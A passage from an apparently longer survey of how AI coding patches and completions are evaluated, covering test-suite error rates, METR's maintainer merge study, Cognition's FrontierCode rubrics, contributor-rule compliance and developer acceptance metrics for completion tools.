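| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% | 45.7% | 25.8% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% | 51.4% | 36.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% | 80.5% | 74.4% |

The result for SWE-bench Verified is close to the 8.5% that PROBE rejected, although the two studies used different agents and wrote their tests differently. Both figures concern only the code's behaviour; METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that maintainers would not merge roughly half of passing patches.

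On DeepSWE, TestJack refuted patches in 1,240 of 6,236 attempts (20%), whereas Datacurve found that the benchmark's tests accepted wrong patches 0.3% of the time. Datacurve's judge may have missed faults that appear only when the code runs, and TestJack may have enforced requirements that the descriptions merely imply. Anyone can rerun the test behind each refutation, so the difference in behaviour is real, though its importance is open to dispute. Datacurve's rate therefore looks too low, but the true rate could be well below TestJack's.

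### What a stricter suite costs

Yao and colleagues describe the problem as three nested sets of behaviour. The smallest contains what the tests check, the next what the description requires, and the largest everything the reference solution does. Wrong patches can pass because the tests check less than the description requires. New tests should check more of what the description requires but nothing beyond it, because another developer could have made different choices about the rest of the reference's behaviour. The sets don't always nest this way. The tests for `get_annotation` and `0-0-0` already go beyond the description, and adding more tests cannot correct them.

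A new test can easily require behavior that the bug report doesn't ask for. Suppose the shop's developer rounds every total to two decimal places, although the bug report concerns only the addition of price and quantity. A system like PROBE could remove the rounding from the reference, find that the existing tests still pass, and add a test in which three items at 0.1 must cost exactly 0.3. In Python, `0.1 * 3` gives 0.30000000000000004, so this test would reject the two-line version with `sum`.

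The report didn't require rounding, though it may be good practice for a shop. Harmless rewrites of the reference reveal tests that depend on names or layout, but they wouldn't expose this problem because they would all still round the total. A person or model has to read the description to detect a test that depends on an optional behaviour.

This kind of screening removes many tests. PROBE discarded 23% of its candidates as too specific to the implementation. In *BackendForge* (2026), a benchmark of web services, a reviewing agent rejected 113 proposed tests because the published specification didn't clearly support them. How well a system screens its tests may affect how many patches it rejects. SWE-ABS, which also adds tests based on altered reference solutions, rejects about 20% of the accepted patches from leading agents on SWE-bench Verified, more than twice the share that PROBE rejects.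 Yao and colleagues object that SWE-ABS's tests can penalise choices such as the exact wording of an error message, so some of the difference may come from rejecting correct patches.

Differing from the reference is weak evidence that a patch is wrong. In PatchDiff, an earlier study that Yao and colleagues cite, reviewers examined patches that behaved differently from the developer's and could confirm a mistake in only 28.6% of them. The reviewers could not tell whether most of the others were right or wrong.

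A test that fairly refutes one patch may be unfair to another. To save money, Yao and colleagues tried a version of TestJack that audits a few patches per task and runs the resulting tests on the others. It cost about 15% as much as the full audit and found 72.4% of the patches that the full audit had refuted, but only 49.2% of the patches it rejected were among them. The researchers attribute this mainly to vague task descriptions, because once a test based on a debatable requirement enters the shared suite, it rejects every patch written to a different reading of the description. The full audit may also have missed some faults, so some of the other rejections may be correct.

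Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWEPATCHTEST*, measured both kinds of error in tests written by coding agents. Their benchmark has 619 tasks and 82,579 patches, of which 27,749 pass the official tests and count as correct. Each agent writes a test suite for an issue, and the benchmark runs it on the patches for that task. These are the results of four of the 12 agents:

| Model writing the tests | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches accepted |
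|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.57% | 50.20% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.91% | 66.76% |
| Kimi K3 | 80.24% | 40.64% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.12% | 76.47% |

GPT-5.6 Sol rejected the most wrong patches but also nearly half the correct ones. Claude Opus 5 did better than Kimi K3 on both measures, so strictness isn't the only factor. A more skilful test writer can reduce both errors to some extent, but no agent did so reliably. The best agent recognised the original bug, accepted every correct patch and rejected every wrong one on 9.21% of tasks.

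A task from the web server Caddy shows how one test suite can make both errors. The server failed to start when a global setting listed several addresses. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests failed on the faulty program and passed on the reference solution. However, they ignored the order of the addresses, which the official tests check, so they accepted a patch that the benchmark counts as wrong. They also required an error when the setting was empty, which the official tests don't, so they rejected a patch that the benchmark counts as correct. The issue mentions neither the order nor the empty setting, so the official tests may also be too strict about the order.

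Such cases make the percentages less certain. Lu and colleagues removed tasks with weak or implementation-specific tests, but they still label a patch correct if it passes the official suite. On DeepSWE, GPT-5.6 Sol's tests accepted only 34.26% of the patches labeled correct. If TestJack is right that many passing DeepSWE patches violate their task descriptions, some of those rejections were justified, and Sol's tests may be less strict than the figure suggests.

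How much each kind of error matters depends on what the tests are for. Suppose that 70 of 100 patches are correct, and that two test suites have the error rates of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. The stricter suite would accept about 35 correct patches and three wrong ones, and the more lenient suite about 54 correct and eight wrong. A team that needs one good patch out of many for the same bug could reasonably choose the stricter suite, since 91% of the patches it accepts are correct, compared with 87% for the other. If the suites were used as benchmarks, the stricter one would give a pass rate of 39% and the more lenient one 61%, when the true rate is 70%.

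## Asking maintainers whether they would merge the change

A patch can pass a fair and thorough test suite and still be unwelcome in the project. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (Dang, Goh et al., 2026) describes an agent's patch for Django that passed every test. Under Django's guidelines, contributors should check true-or-false values with `assertIs`, but the agent added a test that used `assertTrue`. Users would never notice the difference, but a reviewer might well ask for a correction before accepting the patch.

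A correct patch may not be mergeable, meaning good enough for a project's maintainers to accept into the code base. The most direct way to find out is to ask them.

### METR's experiment

In a study published in March 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four active maintainers whether they would merge patches written by AI models. Two maintain the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one the documentation generator Sphinx and one the testing tool pytest, all of which are included in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 patches for 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. The patches came from earlier runs by Epoch AI with five models released between mid-2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and late 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4.5).

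The maintainers worked on GitHub, as they usually do, in a private copy of each repository restored to its old state. They either accepted each patch or requested changes and gave their main reason. They also rated how close the patch was to being mergeable, from 0 to 100%. METR did not tell them whether a model or a person had written each patch, though they may sometimes have guessed from the style or recognised a fix that their project had already merged.

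Of the 296 patches, 265 had passed the official tests. METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests, and used the other 31 to check this assumption. It also made allowances for the models by removing leftover debugging files from their patches and asking the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which nobody had told the models to write.

### Why 34% becomes 50%

The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches. All of them had passed the tests and been merged years earlier, yet the maintainers accepted only about 68%. They rated around 85% as at least four fifths of the way to mergeable, so roughly half of the rejected patches were close to acceptable.

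METR treats 68% as the best score its review process allows and divides the models' acceptance rates by it. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, the adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%. The test scores need no adjustment because all the human patches pass the tests.

On average, the models' test scores were 34.9 percentage points above their raw merge rates and 24.2 points above their adjusted ones. These two gaps are enough to work out the approximate averages:

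| | Pass the tests | Maintainers would merge | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 58% | 23% | 34.9 points |
| Adjusted | 58% | 33% | 24.2 points |

The adjustment is reasonable, but it depends on only 47 human patches. The true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 29 points. METR's standard error for the gap (2.7 points) does not include this uncertainty.

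Dividing by 68% also assumes that maintainers sometimes reject good patches but never accept bad ones. The averages above imply that maintainers accepted about 39% of the patches that passed the tests, which the adjustment raises to 58%. If they also accepted 10% of the unmergeable patches, the true share of mergeable ones would be (39 − 10)/(68 − 10), or 50%. So the adjusted figures may slightly overstate the share of mergeable patches.

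METR also applied a more lenient standard, counting a patch as a success if it passed the tests and a maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to mergeable. The models' adjusted scores were still only about half their test scores.

### Why maintainers rejected patches that passed

Maintainers who rejected a patch chose among three main reasons: it didn't fix the reported problem, it broke other code, or its code quality was poor, for instance because it was verbose or ignored the project's standards. Better tests could in principle catch the first two faults, but usually not the third.

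The reasons patches failed varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed without solving the problem. Claude Opus 4 had almost the same merge rate as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its failed patches worked and only needed tidying, whereas Claude 3.7 Sonnet's had more often failed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality.

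GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models, although similar numbers of their patches passed the tests: 61 for GPT-5, 60 for Claude Opus 4 and 63 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR also estimated the length of task that each model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. This was 39 minutes for GPT-5 and 35 for Claude Opus 4 when success was judged by the tests, but only two and four minutes, respectively, when it was judged by the maintainers' decisions. These estimates are unstable because few SWE-bench tasks are very short or very long.

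### What the study leaves open

The models had one attempt each and could not revise their patches after a review. Human contributors usually revise after comments, and the human patches in the study had already been through that process. An agent could fix many of the style complaints in a few minutes. METR therefore claims only that a test score overstates how often a model's first attempt is mergeable, not that models are unable to write mergeable code.

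The reviews also differed from normal reviews. The old repositories' automatic checks no longer ran, so the maintainers had to rely on METR's statement that a patch had passed a test-based grader. The issues were old, and standards may have changed since the project merged the original fix, which could explain some of the rejections of human patches. METR checked whether seeing the same issue several times made the maintainers harsher or more lenient, and found no evidence that it did.

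The small number of reviewers is a larger worry. The adjusted gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest each had only one maintainer as a reviewer, so their gaps could reflect either the project's standards or that person's strictness.

The study is weak evidence on whether the gap is growing. METR estimated that test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than adjusted merge rates, with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that were the best available at their release, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. On scikit-learn, the gap narrowed. *Are LLMs not getting better?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, fitted a flat line, a single step up and a steady rise to the merge rates, and tested how well each predicted the result of a model left out of the fit. The flat line did best, and the essay concluded that models had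 not improved at programming for over a year. Five models are far too few to support that conclusion, and as a reader pointed out, they mix flagship and mid-range models. Merge rates also don't measure improvement among patches that maintainers would still reject, such as Claude Opus 4's shift from broken patches to untidy ones.

All five models are now old, so neither their merge rates nor the 24-point gap can be assumed to hold for a model released in late 2026.

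### Why so few false rejects?

METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests, which would be unfair to the models if the tests often rejected good patches. The maintainers reviewed 31 failing patches, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch. This seems hard to reconcile with OpenAI's audit, which found serious flaws in most of the tasks it examined.

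The two results come from different sets of tasks. OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model kept failing, so impossible tasks are overrepresented in its set. METR's failures include ordinary tasks that an older model got wrong.

OpenAI and METR also counted different things. OpenAI counted a task as flawed if its tests could reject a correct solution. METR counted a false reject only if the tests had failed a model's patch that a maintainer would merge. In the pylint task, a model's patch could fail because the tests import `get_annotation`, a function name the task never mentions, and the patch could also contain clumsy code or a bug. OpenAI would still count that task as flawed, but METR would not count a false reject if those other problems would keep a maintainer from merging the patch.

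One issue in 27 is also weak evidence, especially as METR did not choose the patches at random. The true rate could be as high as 19%. In that case the models' average raw merge rate would be about 8 points higher and the raw gap would shrink from 35 points to 27, but the main finding would still hold.

### How much reviewers disagree

Human reviewers disagreed about patches before models began writing them. *Code Reviews with Divergent Review Scores* (Hirao, McIntosh and colleagues, 2021) examines 49,694 reviews from OpenStack and Qt, two large open-source communities whose reviewers give patches positive or negative scores. Depending on the project, 15% to 37% of the patch revisions studied received both positive and negative scores. When the positive and negative scores were equally strong, the project still accepted the patch 71% of the time.

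In one Qt review, the first reviewer gave a patch the top score of +2, and another gave it −2 because they thought it should cover more. They argued for five days without agreeing, and the author later abandoned the patch. Neither reviewer was obviously wrong, but a benchmark using only one reviewer's score would have recorded a clear verdict.

People also disagree on smaller judgements. In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), three experts sorted 60 review comments into real bugs, valid suggestions and noise. Each pair of experts agreed on between 48% and 75% of the comments. *VeeReview* (2026) asked people to judge how well pull requests paired the work done with checks of that work. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.154, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. The study had set a minimum of 0.61 in advance. One rater's labels followed whether the project had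 merged the change, although the raters had been told to judge something else.

Disagreement between reviewers affects a model's average score less than it affects the verdict on a single patch. If reviewers are randomly harsh or lenient, their errors mostly cancel out over a few hundred patches. But a reviewer who is always strict lowers every score they give, and adding more reviewers per project would help with this, while adding more patches would not.

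Researchers could avoid staged reviews by counting the pull requests that projects merge. *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025) did this for pull requests meant to make software faster. Projects merged 57% of those from agents and 65% of those from people, so humans fall well short of 100% here too. But real merge decisions also depend on things other than the code. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) examined 8,106 pull requests in which agents tried to fix something. Common reasons for not merging included workflow and timing as well as failing tests and incomplete fixes.

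A merge doesn't guarantee quality either. In the optimisation study, the median merged pull request from an agent was merged after 0.03 hours (under two minutes), hardly long enough for a careful review. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) re-ran 30 merged performance fixes by agents. Eighteen delivered the improvement on the main workload, while nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower. METR's maintainers were paid by the hour, with a bonus for reviews that their peers rated highly, so they probably reviewed changes more carefully than many projects do.

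### FrontierCode turns a maintainer's judgement into a grader

Asking maintainers about every patch is slow and has to be repeated for each new model. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to ask them once. FrontierCode is a benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. For its first version, released in June 2026, more than 20 open-source maintainers wrote 150 tasks for 36 repositories they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. For every task, the maintainer also wrote a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for what makes a patch mergeable, which a program can apply to any number of patches.

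Each criterion is either a blocker, which a patch must meet for the maintainer to merge it, or a non-blocker, which affects only the patch's quality. A patch that fails any blocker scores 0, even if it meets every other criterion. Otherwise, its score is the percentage of the rubric's points that it earns. Suppose the rubric for the shop's billing bug has blockers worth 6 points in total and two non-blockers worth 2 points each, one for a clear variable name and one for type hints. A patch that meets everything except the type hints earns 8 of the 10 points and scores 80%.

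FrontierCode checks the criteria in six ways:

| What it checks | How | Passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Run the hidden tests | All pass |
| Behaviour of open-ended solutions | Adapt the tests to the solution, then run them | All pass |
| Build, formatting and existing features | Run a command | The command reports no error |
| The model's own tests | Run them on the unfixed code | They fail |
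| Scope | Compare the edits with set limits | The edits stay within them |
| Code quality | A judge model reads the patch | Its score reaches a threshold |

Running the model's own tests on the unfixed code catches tests that could not have revealed the bug. In the shop's program, the test with a price of 2 and a quantity of 2 passes on the faulty code, so this check would reject it. In *Merged, Not Measured*, the tests that came with merged fixes passed on the unfixed code in 17 of 28 cases.

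It is only a minimum, though. As with HumanEvo's new functions, any test that calls a newly added helper fails on the old code, even if the test checks nothing useful.

Scope limits can restrict which files a patch may touch, cap the number of changed lines, or use a model to check that the change stays inside one function. A reviewer has to read every line, so a correct fix that also reorganises three unrelated files creates extra work. A limit set too close to the maintainer's own solution could reject a sound design that needs another file.

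Adapting the tests addresses false rejects caused by names and wording. In the shop's program, the hidden tests might import `line_total` when a model has named its helper `item_cost`. A tool called mutagent uses a language model to edit the tests, or sometimes the application code, to fit the solution. The tests then run as usual. This would have kept older benchmarks from rejecting many correct patches, but a model that edits tests can also make them too easy, as Aggarwal and Hu's experiment with loosened tests suggests.

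Each task's author tests the rubric by trying to earn a passing score with a deliberately bad patch, then by writing a valid solution that differs from the reference to see whether the rubric wrongly fails it. The author must also write four solutions of varying quality whose scores spread from 0 to 100%. Other reviewers then review the task, and Cognition's researchers solve a random subset of the tasks themselves.

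### A warning message that works but fails review

One FrontierCode task concerns a C++ tool called jsonschema, which prints warnings from many places in its code. The model must write a helper, `LOG_WARNING()`, that adds the prefix `warning:` and sends the text to standard error, the channel that programs use for problems. It must then use the helper for every warning. Some warnings run over several lines, and these cause the trouble. A shortened example of what the maintainer wants looks like this:

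```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This option is deprecated\n"
              << "Use the new one instead\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently wrote the equivalent of this:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This option is deprecated\n";
std::cerr << "Use the new one instead\n";
```

`std::cerr` is C++'s name for standard error, so both versions print the same text today. If the maintainer later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a log file, the first version will send the whole warning to the file, but the second will send only the first line there and the rest to the screen. The maintainer would then have to find and fix each such warning by hand, which is the work the helper is meant to prevent.

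The rubric counts this as a blocker, so the second version scores 0. A test that compares the printed output gives the same result for both versions. Another test could catch the difference by swapping in a helper that writes elsewhere and checking that the whole message arrives there, but someone would first have to think of the problem.

The criterion is fair because the instructions call for the helper in every warning, and the second half of a warning is still part of it. The zero is more debatable. The patch does most of what the maintainer asked and one review comment would probably fix it, yet it gets the same score as a patch that doesn't compile. On METR's scale from 0 to 100%, the two would have received different scores.

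### What version 2.0 changed

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) raised the standard. Its tasks come from 55% more repositories and have 43% more blockers. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines than those of version 1.1, an intermediate revision.

Adding blockers lowers scores even if models meet each one as often as before. If a model meets each blocker 95% of the time, independently of the others, it meets all seven in 70% of attempts and all ten in 60%. The leading model's score of 45.5% on version 2.0 therefore can't be compared directly with scores on earlier versions.

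The new version puts more weight on what Cognition calls thoroughness, which means meeting requirements that the instructions leave out but a careful developer would infer from them and the code. For example, the instructions may describe a bug in one place when similar code nearby has the same bug. In the shop's program, if a customer reports a wrong total from `order_total` and `invoice_total` also adds where it should multiply, a thorough patch fixes both functions.

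Such criteria resemble the hidden requirements that made older benchmarks unfair. They are fair if the repository gives enough evidence to work the requirement out, as it does for the second plus sign but not for the name of an unmentioned helper. Thoroughness can also conflict with the scope limits, which penalize a model for straying from the instructions even when being thorough means doing more than they state. The two Qt reviewers disagreed over this question. FrontierCode settles it for each task according to what one maintainer prefers.

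In 80% of version 2.0's tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, up from 60% in the first version, often because reviewers found subtle faults in the original change. In one case an auditing agent found a security hole in the merged code, which Cognition reported to the project. These revisions make the reference solutions better, but they also mean that "mergeable" here is a higher standard than the project applied at the time, and some of the original human changes might fail it.

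### Two meanings of "81% lower"

Lu and colleagues support FrontierCode's accuracy with an 81% reduction in errors, but they describe that reduction in two ways. In the summary of their announcement, they report an 81% lower false positive rate than SWE-bench Pro, where "false positive" means a false accept. Later in the announcement, they report an 81% reduction in all misclassifications, including false rejects, compared with "other leading benchmarks".

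The difference is large. Datacurve's error rates for SWE-bench Pro, which VentureBeat reported (8.5% for wrong patches and 24% for correct ones), serve for an illustration, though Cognition may have measured others. Suppose a model writes 100 patches and 60 are correct:

| Grader | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches rejected | Total errors | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro, by Datacurve's rates | 3.4 | 14.4 | 17.8 | 49% |
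| 81% fewer false accepts only | 0.6 | 14.4 | 15.0 | 46% |
| 81% fewer errors of both kinds | 0.6 | 2.7 | 3.4 | 58% |

If the claim covers only false accepts, total errors fall by less than a sixth, and the measured score moves further from the true 60%. If it also covers false rejects, the grader is very nearly right. Anyone quoting the figure should say which version they mean and remember that SWE-bench Pro is a low bar for comparison, because OpenAI found many broken tasks in it.

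### Private tasks and a company's interest

Lu and colleagues said in their announcement that they had no plans to publish the tasks, because models could learn the answers in training. This is a good reason, since memorised fixes did spoil SWE-bench Verified. But without the tasks, outsiders can't check whether a blocker is reasonable or whether the adapted tests are too lenient, and they can't run the kind of public audit that exposed SWE-bench's faults.

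Cognition also sells a coding agent, Devin, so it has a commercial interest in what counts as good agent-written code. Devin is one of the programs that run the models in the benchmark, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. Nothing suggests that Cognition has biased the results, and models from Anthropic and OpenAI lead its table. Still, Epoch AI takes its FrontierCode scores from Cognition's data, so matching scores on the two sites are not independent confirmation.

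Lu and colleagues write that maintainers would approve any patch that meets the criteria, but they support this by citing the care that went into the rubrics and praise from the maintainers who wrote them. The most useful evidence would be an experiment like METR's. Maintainers who had not written the rubrics could review a mix of passing and failing patches without knowing the scores.

*SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a public alternative that scores patches without a judge model. It starts from comments in real code reviews. In one review, a contributor to the Python library Pydantic wanted to add a feature by changing a public format, and a reviewer objected that this would break other people's code. The contributor switched to a new optional parameter. Tests can then check whether the feature works and whether code written for the old format still runs.

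A language model then plants a similar bug in another repository and writes both kinds of test. It must also produce one repair that passes only the first kind and one that passes both, which shows that the extra requirement is separate and can be met. The benchmark has 303 such tasks from 75 repositories. Four models produced 644 repairs that worked, but 221 of these (34%) broke the reviewer's requirement, even though the task had stated it. To keep the benchmark objective, He and colleagues discard comments about naming, formatting and documentation, so it leaves out much of what a maintainer means by taste. The LOG_WARNING problem would enter such a benchmark only if somebody turned it into a test.

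### Standards that differ between projects

A single mergeability score also averages over projects with different requirements. Dang and colleagues collected 823 mandatory rules from the contributor guides of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified, and only 12 of those rules resembled a rule in another project. Some projects' rules contradict each other. For example, Django requires an issue number in the message describing a change, and Flask forbids one.

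FrontierCode sensibly lets each maintainer set the standard for their own repository and gives the model the project's guidelines. But its average measures how often a model satisfies the particular maintainers Cognition recruited, so a company with unusual conventions could get quite different results.

Dang and colleagues turned each written rule into a small program that checks an agent's work, including the commands it ran. For example, SymPy limits the first line of a change's description to 71 characters, which a program can count. Across four models and two agent programs, agents broke 43.1% of the rules that applied to their tasks. Two engineers inspected a sample of the checking programs and accepted 87.2% of them, so some recorded violations are probably mistakes.

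Many of these violations would not stop a merge. A maintainer can correct a long first line, for example, in seconds. The violations also reflect what agents read more than what they can do. The agents had the address of the guidelines and instructions to look at them, but they searched for the rules in only 28.9% of runs. When Dang and colleagues gave the agents the rules in a file, compliance rose by 8.75 percentage points on average.

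## Measuring completions by what developers accept and keep

Developers who use a completion tool judge its suggestions all day, either pressing Tab to insert one or ignoring it and typing on. Companies can record these reactions in huge numbers. Cursor's completion model alone handles over 400 million requests a day. The records come from real work and require neither a reference solution nor tests, but a developer's reaction is only indirect evidence of whether the code was right.

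### What a tool can record

*Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022) defined several common measures using data from GitHub Copilot. The acceptance rate is the share of displayed suggestions that developers accept. The persistence rate is the share of accepted suggestions that are still unchanged after a set time, from 30 seconds to ten minutes. Fuzzy persistence also counts a suggestion as kept if its edit distance from the original is below 33%.

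Other measures count characters, such as accepted and retained characters, which are those that a developer accepts and doesn't later remove. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) uses the ratio of completed code, which divides the number of characters that completion inserts by the total number written. *Mellum* (2025), on JetBrains' completion models, includes the editor's ordinary built-in completion in this ratio, so a high value doesn't come entirely from the model.

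Over four weeks, the average user in the study by Ziegler and colleagues saw 1,872 suggestions and accepted 504 of them (27%). Ten minutes after acceptance, 241 (48%) were unchanged and 382 (76%) were at least mostly unchanged, so the share that developers kept depends on whether lightly edited suggestions count.

Suppose a tool suggests the shop's wrong line, `total = price + qty`, and the developer accepts it:

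| What the developer does next | Accepted | Unchanged | Mostly unchanged | Characters kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlooks the mistake | Yes | Yes | Yes | 19 |
| Changes `+` to `*` | Yes | No | Yes | 18 |
| Deletes the line and writes another | Yes | No | No | 0 |

The suggestion scores best when nobody notices that it is wrong.

### Raising the acceptance rate without a better model

Ziegler and colleagues warn that a tool could raise its acceptance rate by cutting suggestions in half. If developers accept 30 of 100 suggestions, showing the second half of each only after they accept the first would raise that to about 60 of 130, or 46%, for the same code. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports a similar problem in practice, where optimising for acceptance favoured short, simple suggestions. The company now also optimises for accepted and retained characters. Splitting suggestions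 doesn't increase the number of these characters, but suggesting long stretches of boilerplate does.

A tool can also raise its acceptance rate by showing fewer suggestions. Cursor, for example, shows a prediction only when the model is confident enough. If a tool with a 30% acceptance rate hid 40 of every 100 suggestions, and developers would have accepted only two of those 40, the rate would rise to 28 out of 60, or 47%. Users benefit from fewer interruptions, but the model is no better at writing code.

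Speed also affects how much developers accept and keep. GitHub reports that its newer model increased the acceptance rate by 12% and retained characters by 20%, while reducing the delay by 35%. Some of the gain may have come from suggestions arriving before the developer had typed past them.

Acceptance also depends on who is using the tool and when. Ziegler and colleagues found that Copilot users in the United States accepted 23.5% of suggestions at weekends and 21.2% during weekday working hours. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that accepted suggestions tended to involve developers and projects with higher past acceptance rates. Two models' rates are therefore comparable only if the company assigns users or requests to them at random, in an A/B experiment. GitHub runs such experiments on its most promising models, after offline tests and trials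 by its own and Microsoft's engineers.

### Feeling productive and saving time

Ziegler and colleagues surveyed users of Copilot's technical preview to find out whether acceptance reflects productivity. They matched 2,047 responses to usage data and averaged each person's agreement with 12 statements, such as "I complete tasks faster when using GitHub Copilot." The acceptance rate had the highest correlation with this average, at 0.24, while the persistence rate after ten minutes was uncorrelated with it.

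A correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation between users. The survey also compares people who all used the same tool, and someone who likes Copilot may both accept more suggestions and rate it higher. The survey is therefore weak evidence that switching to a model with a higher acceptance rate would make anyone more productive.

In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) timed programmers instead. They gave 243 participants, mostly students, 35 minutes to solve short tasks with automatic completions, a chat assistant or no AI help. Participants without AI help averaged 400 seconds per task.

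| Model | Completions accepted | Change in time per task | Helpfulness rating (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 15% | −78 seconds | 5.09 |
| CodeLlama-7b | 9% | +10 seconds | 4.19 |
| CodeLlama-34b | 5% | −64 seconds | 3.3 |

Participants accepted the smaller CodeLlama model's suggestions at a higher rate than the larger one's, but of the two, only the larger model appeared to save time. They also kept the larger model's accepted suggestions for longer, so in this study persistence matched time savings better than acceptance did. This evidence is weak because the times combine completion and chat users, only GPT-3.5's time saving was statistically significant, and the difference in acceptance between the two CodeLlama models could be due to chance.

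The helpfulness ratings follow the same order as acceptance. This fits the Copilot survey, and both studies suggest that acceptance reflects developers' opinion of a tool better than it reflects the time the tool saves them. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that CodeLlama-34b's acceptance was low partly because some of its completions ignored the surrounding code or were in the wrong programming language.

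Offline scores did not predict the size of the time savings either. GPT-3.5's chat version scored 85% higher on HumanEval than CodeLlama-34b's, but its users were only 8.3% faster, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

### Choosing between two suggestions

*Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) had developers compare models directly. Its Visual Studio Code extension shows two completions from different models, one above the other. Tab inserts the upper one, Shift+Tab inserts the lower one, and each choice counts as a vote. In three months, 1,642 users cast 11,604 votes on ten models. The extension served over 4.5 million suggestions in that time, so users voted on well under 1% of the pairs.

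Chi and colleagues turned the votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model i a strength βᵢ such that:

probability that i beats j = e^βᵢ / (e^βᵢ + e^βⱼ)

The strongest model, DeepSeek Coder, had a strength of 0.07, and the weakest, GPT-4o mini, had −0.15. The formula gives DeepSeek Coder a 55% chance of winning a vote between them, which seems a small lead for the best model over the worst.

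The order of display helps to explain this. Users chose the upper completion 86% of the time. The extension randomises the order, so no model benefits, but the habit hides differences in quality. Suppose that people take the upper completion in 72% of votes regardless of quality, and choose the better one regardless of position in the other 28%. This matches the observed 86%, and DeepSeek Coder would have to win about 70% of the considered votes to reach 55% overall. This is only a rough estimate. Users took a median of six seconds to choose the upper completion, so many probably read it and accepted it because it was good enough.

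Longer completions also won more often, even after Chi and colleagues accounted for which model wrote them. Paired votes therefore favor longer completions, whereas short suggestions can inflate acceptance rates. Adjusting for length and speed reordered some models in the middle of the ranking but left the top and bottom groups intact.

The ranking had rank correlations of only −0.15 to 0.10 with three fixed-task benchmarks (LiveBench, LiveCodeBench and BigCodeBench). Its correlation with the coding votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chat answers, was higher, at 0.62. Chi and colleagues conclude that human feedback reflects something that fixed benchmarks miss. But these correlations are very uncertain because they cover at most ten models. A true correlation of 0.5 could easily appear as 0.1, and 0.62 falls just short of statistical significance.

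Algorithm problems, which are common in such benchmarks, also made up only 18% of what Copilot Arena's users were working on. Chi and colleagues compared votes on these problems with votes on website and server code, and found that the win rate shifted substantially in 28 of 90 possible cases. When they compared Python with other languages, it did so in six. A benchmark with more typical tasks might agree better with developers' choices, even if it still used tests.

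### Benchmarks that draw on usage data

*Codev-Bench* used records from a commercial completion tool to decide what to test. General statements made up 68.5% of completions and function bodies 5.7%. About 49% of completions filled a whole line and another 32% filled part of one. In over 20% of cases, the function had no code after the cursor.

The benchmark therefore includes tasks in which the code after the cursor is missing, and others in which the model should add nothing because the block is already finished. Codegemma-7b passed the tests on 53.85% of full blocks when given the code on both sides of the cursor, but on only 4.84% when the code after the cursor was incomplete.

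*Codev-Bench* takes its kinds of task from the usage data, but not their proportions. Statements make up about a third of its full-block tasks, less than half their share in the tool's records. An average score on the benchmark therefore gives harder, rarer completions more weight than they have in daily use.

*Codev-Bench* also supports its criticism of edit similarity (ES) with correlations between models' average ES and their pass rates. These were 0.79 for full blocks, 0.99 for parts of blocks, 0.53 with incomplete code after the cursor and 0.82 with passages retrieved from other files. The 0.53 may be partly due to the difficulty of those tasks, since no model passed more than 8% of them and pass rates therefore varied little. ES appears adequate here for separating strong models from weak ones, but the correlations don't show that it can judge a single completion.

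Wu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *RepoMasterEval*, used data from a working tool to check a benchmark's scores. Their 288 tasks hide a line, block or function that the project's tests cover, in six Python and TypeScript repositories. They added 186 tests to catch deliberately planted mistakes, which lowered every model's pass rate. ByteDance then compared scores with acceptance rates for successive versions of its own completion model. The table shows changes from the original version, with the last two columns covering *RepoMasterEval*'s Python tasks and Python users:

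| Version | HumanEval | Pass rate, Python | Acceptance rate, Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | +0.8% | −0.9% | −0.1% |
| 1.2 | −8.9% | +6.3% | +1.4% |
| 1.3 | −14.8% | +5.1% | +1.2% |

HumanEval scores favored the earlier versions, but developers accepted more completions from the later ones. Wu and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.96 between *RepoMasterEval* scores and acceptance. This is encouraging, but it covers only a few versions of one company's model. Each version was in use for about a month, and the paper describes no random assignment, so changes in users or projects may have contributed to the differences in acceptance. Acceptance is also an imperfect standard for judging a benchmark, for the reasons above.

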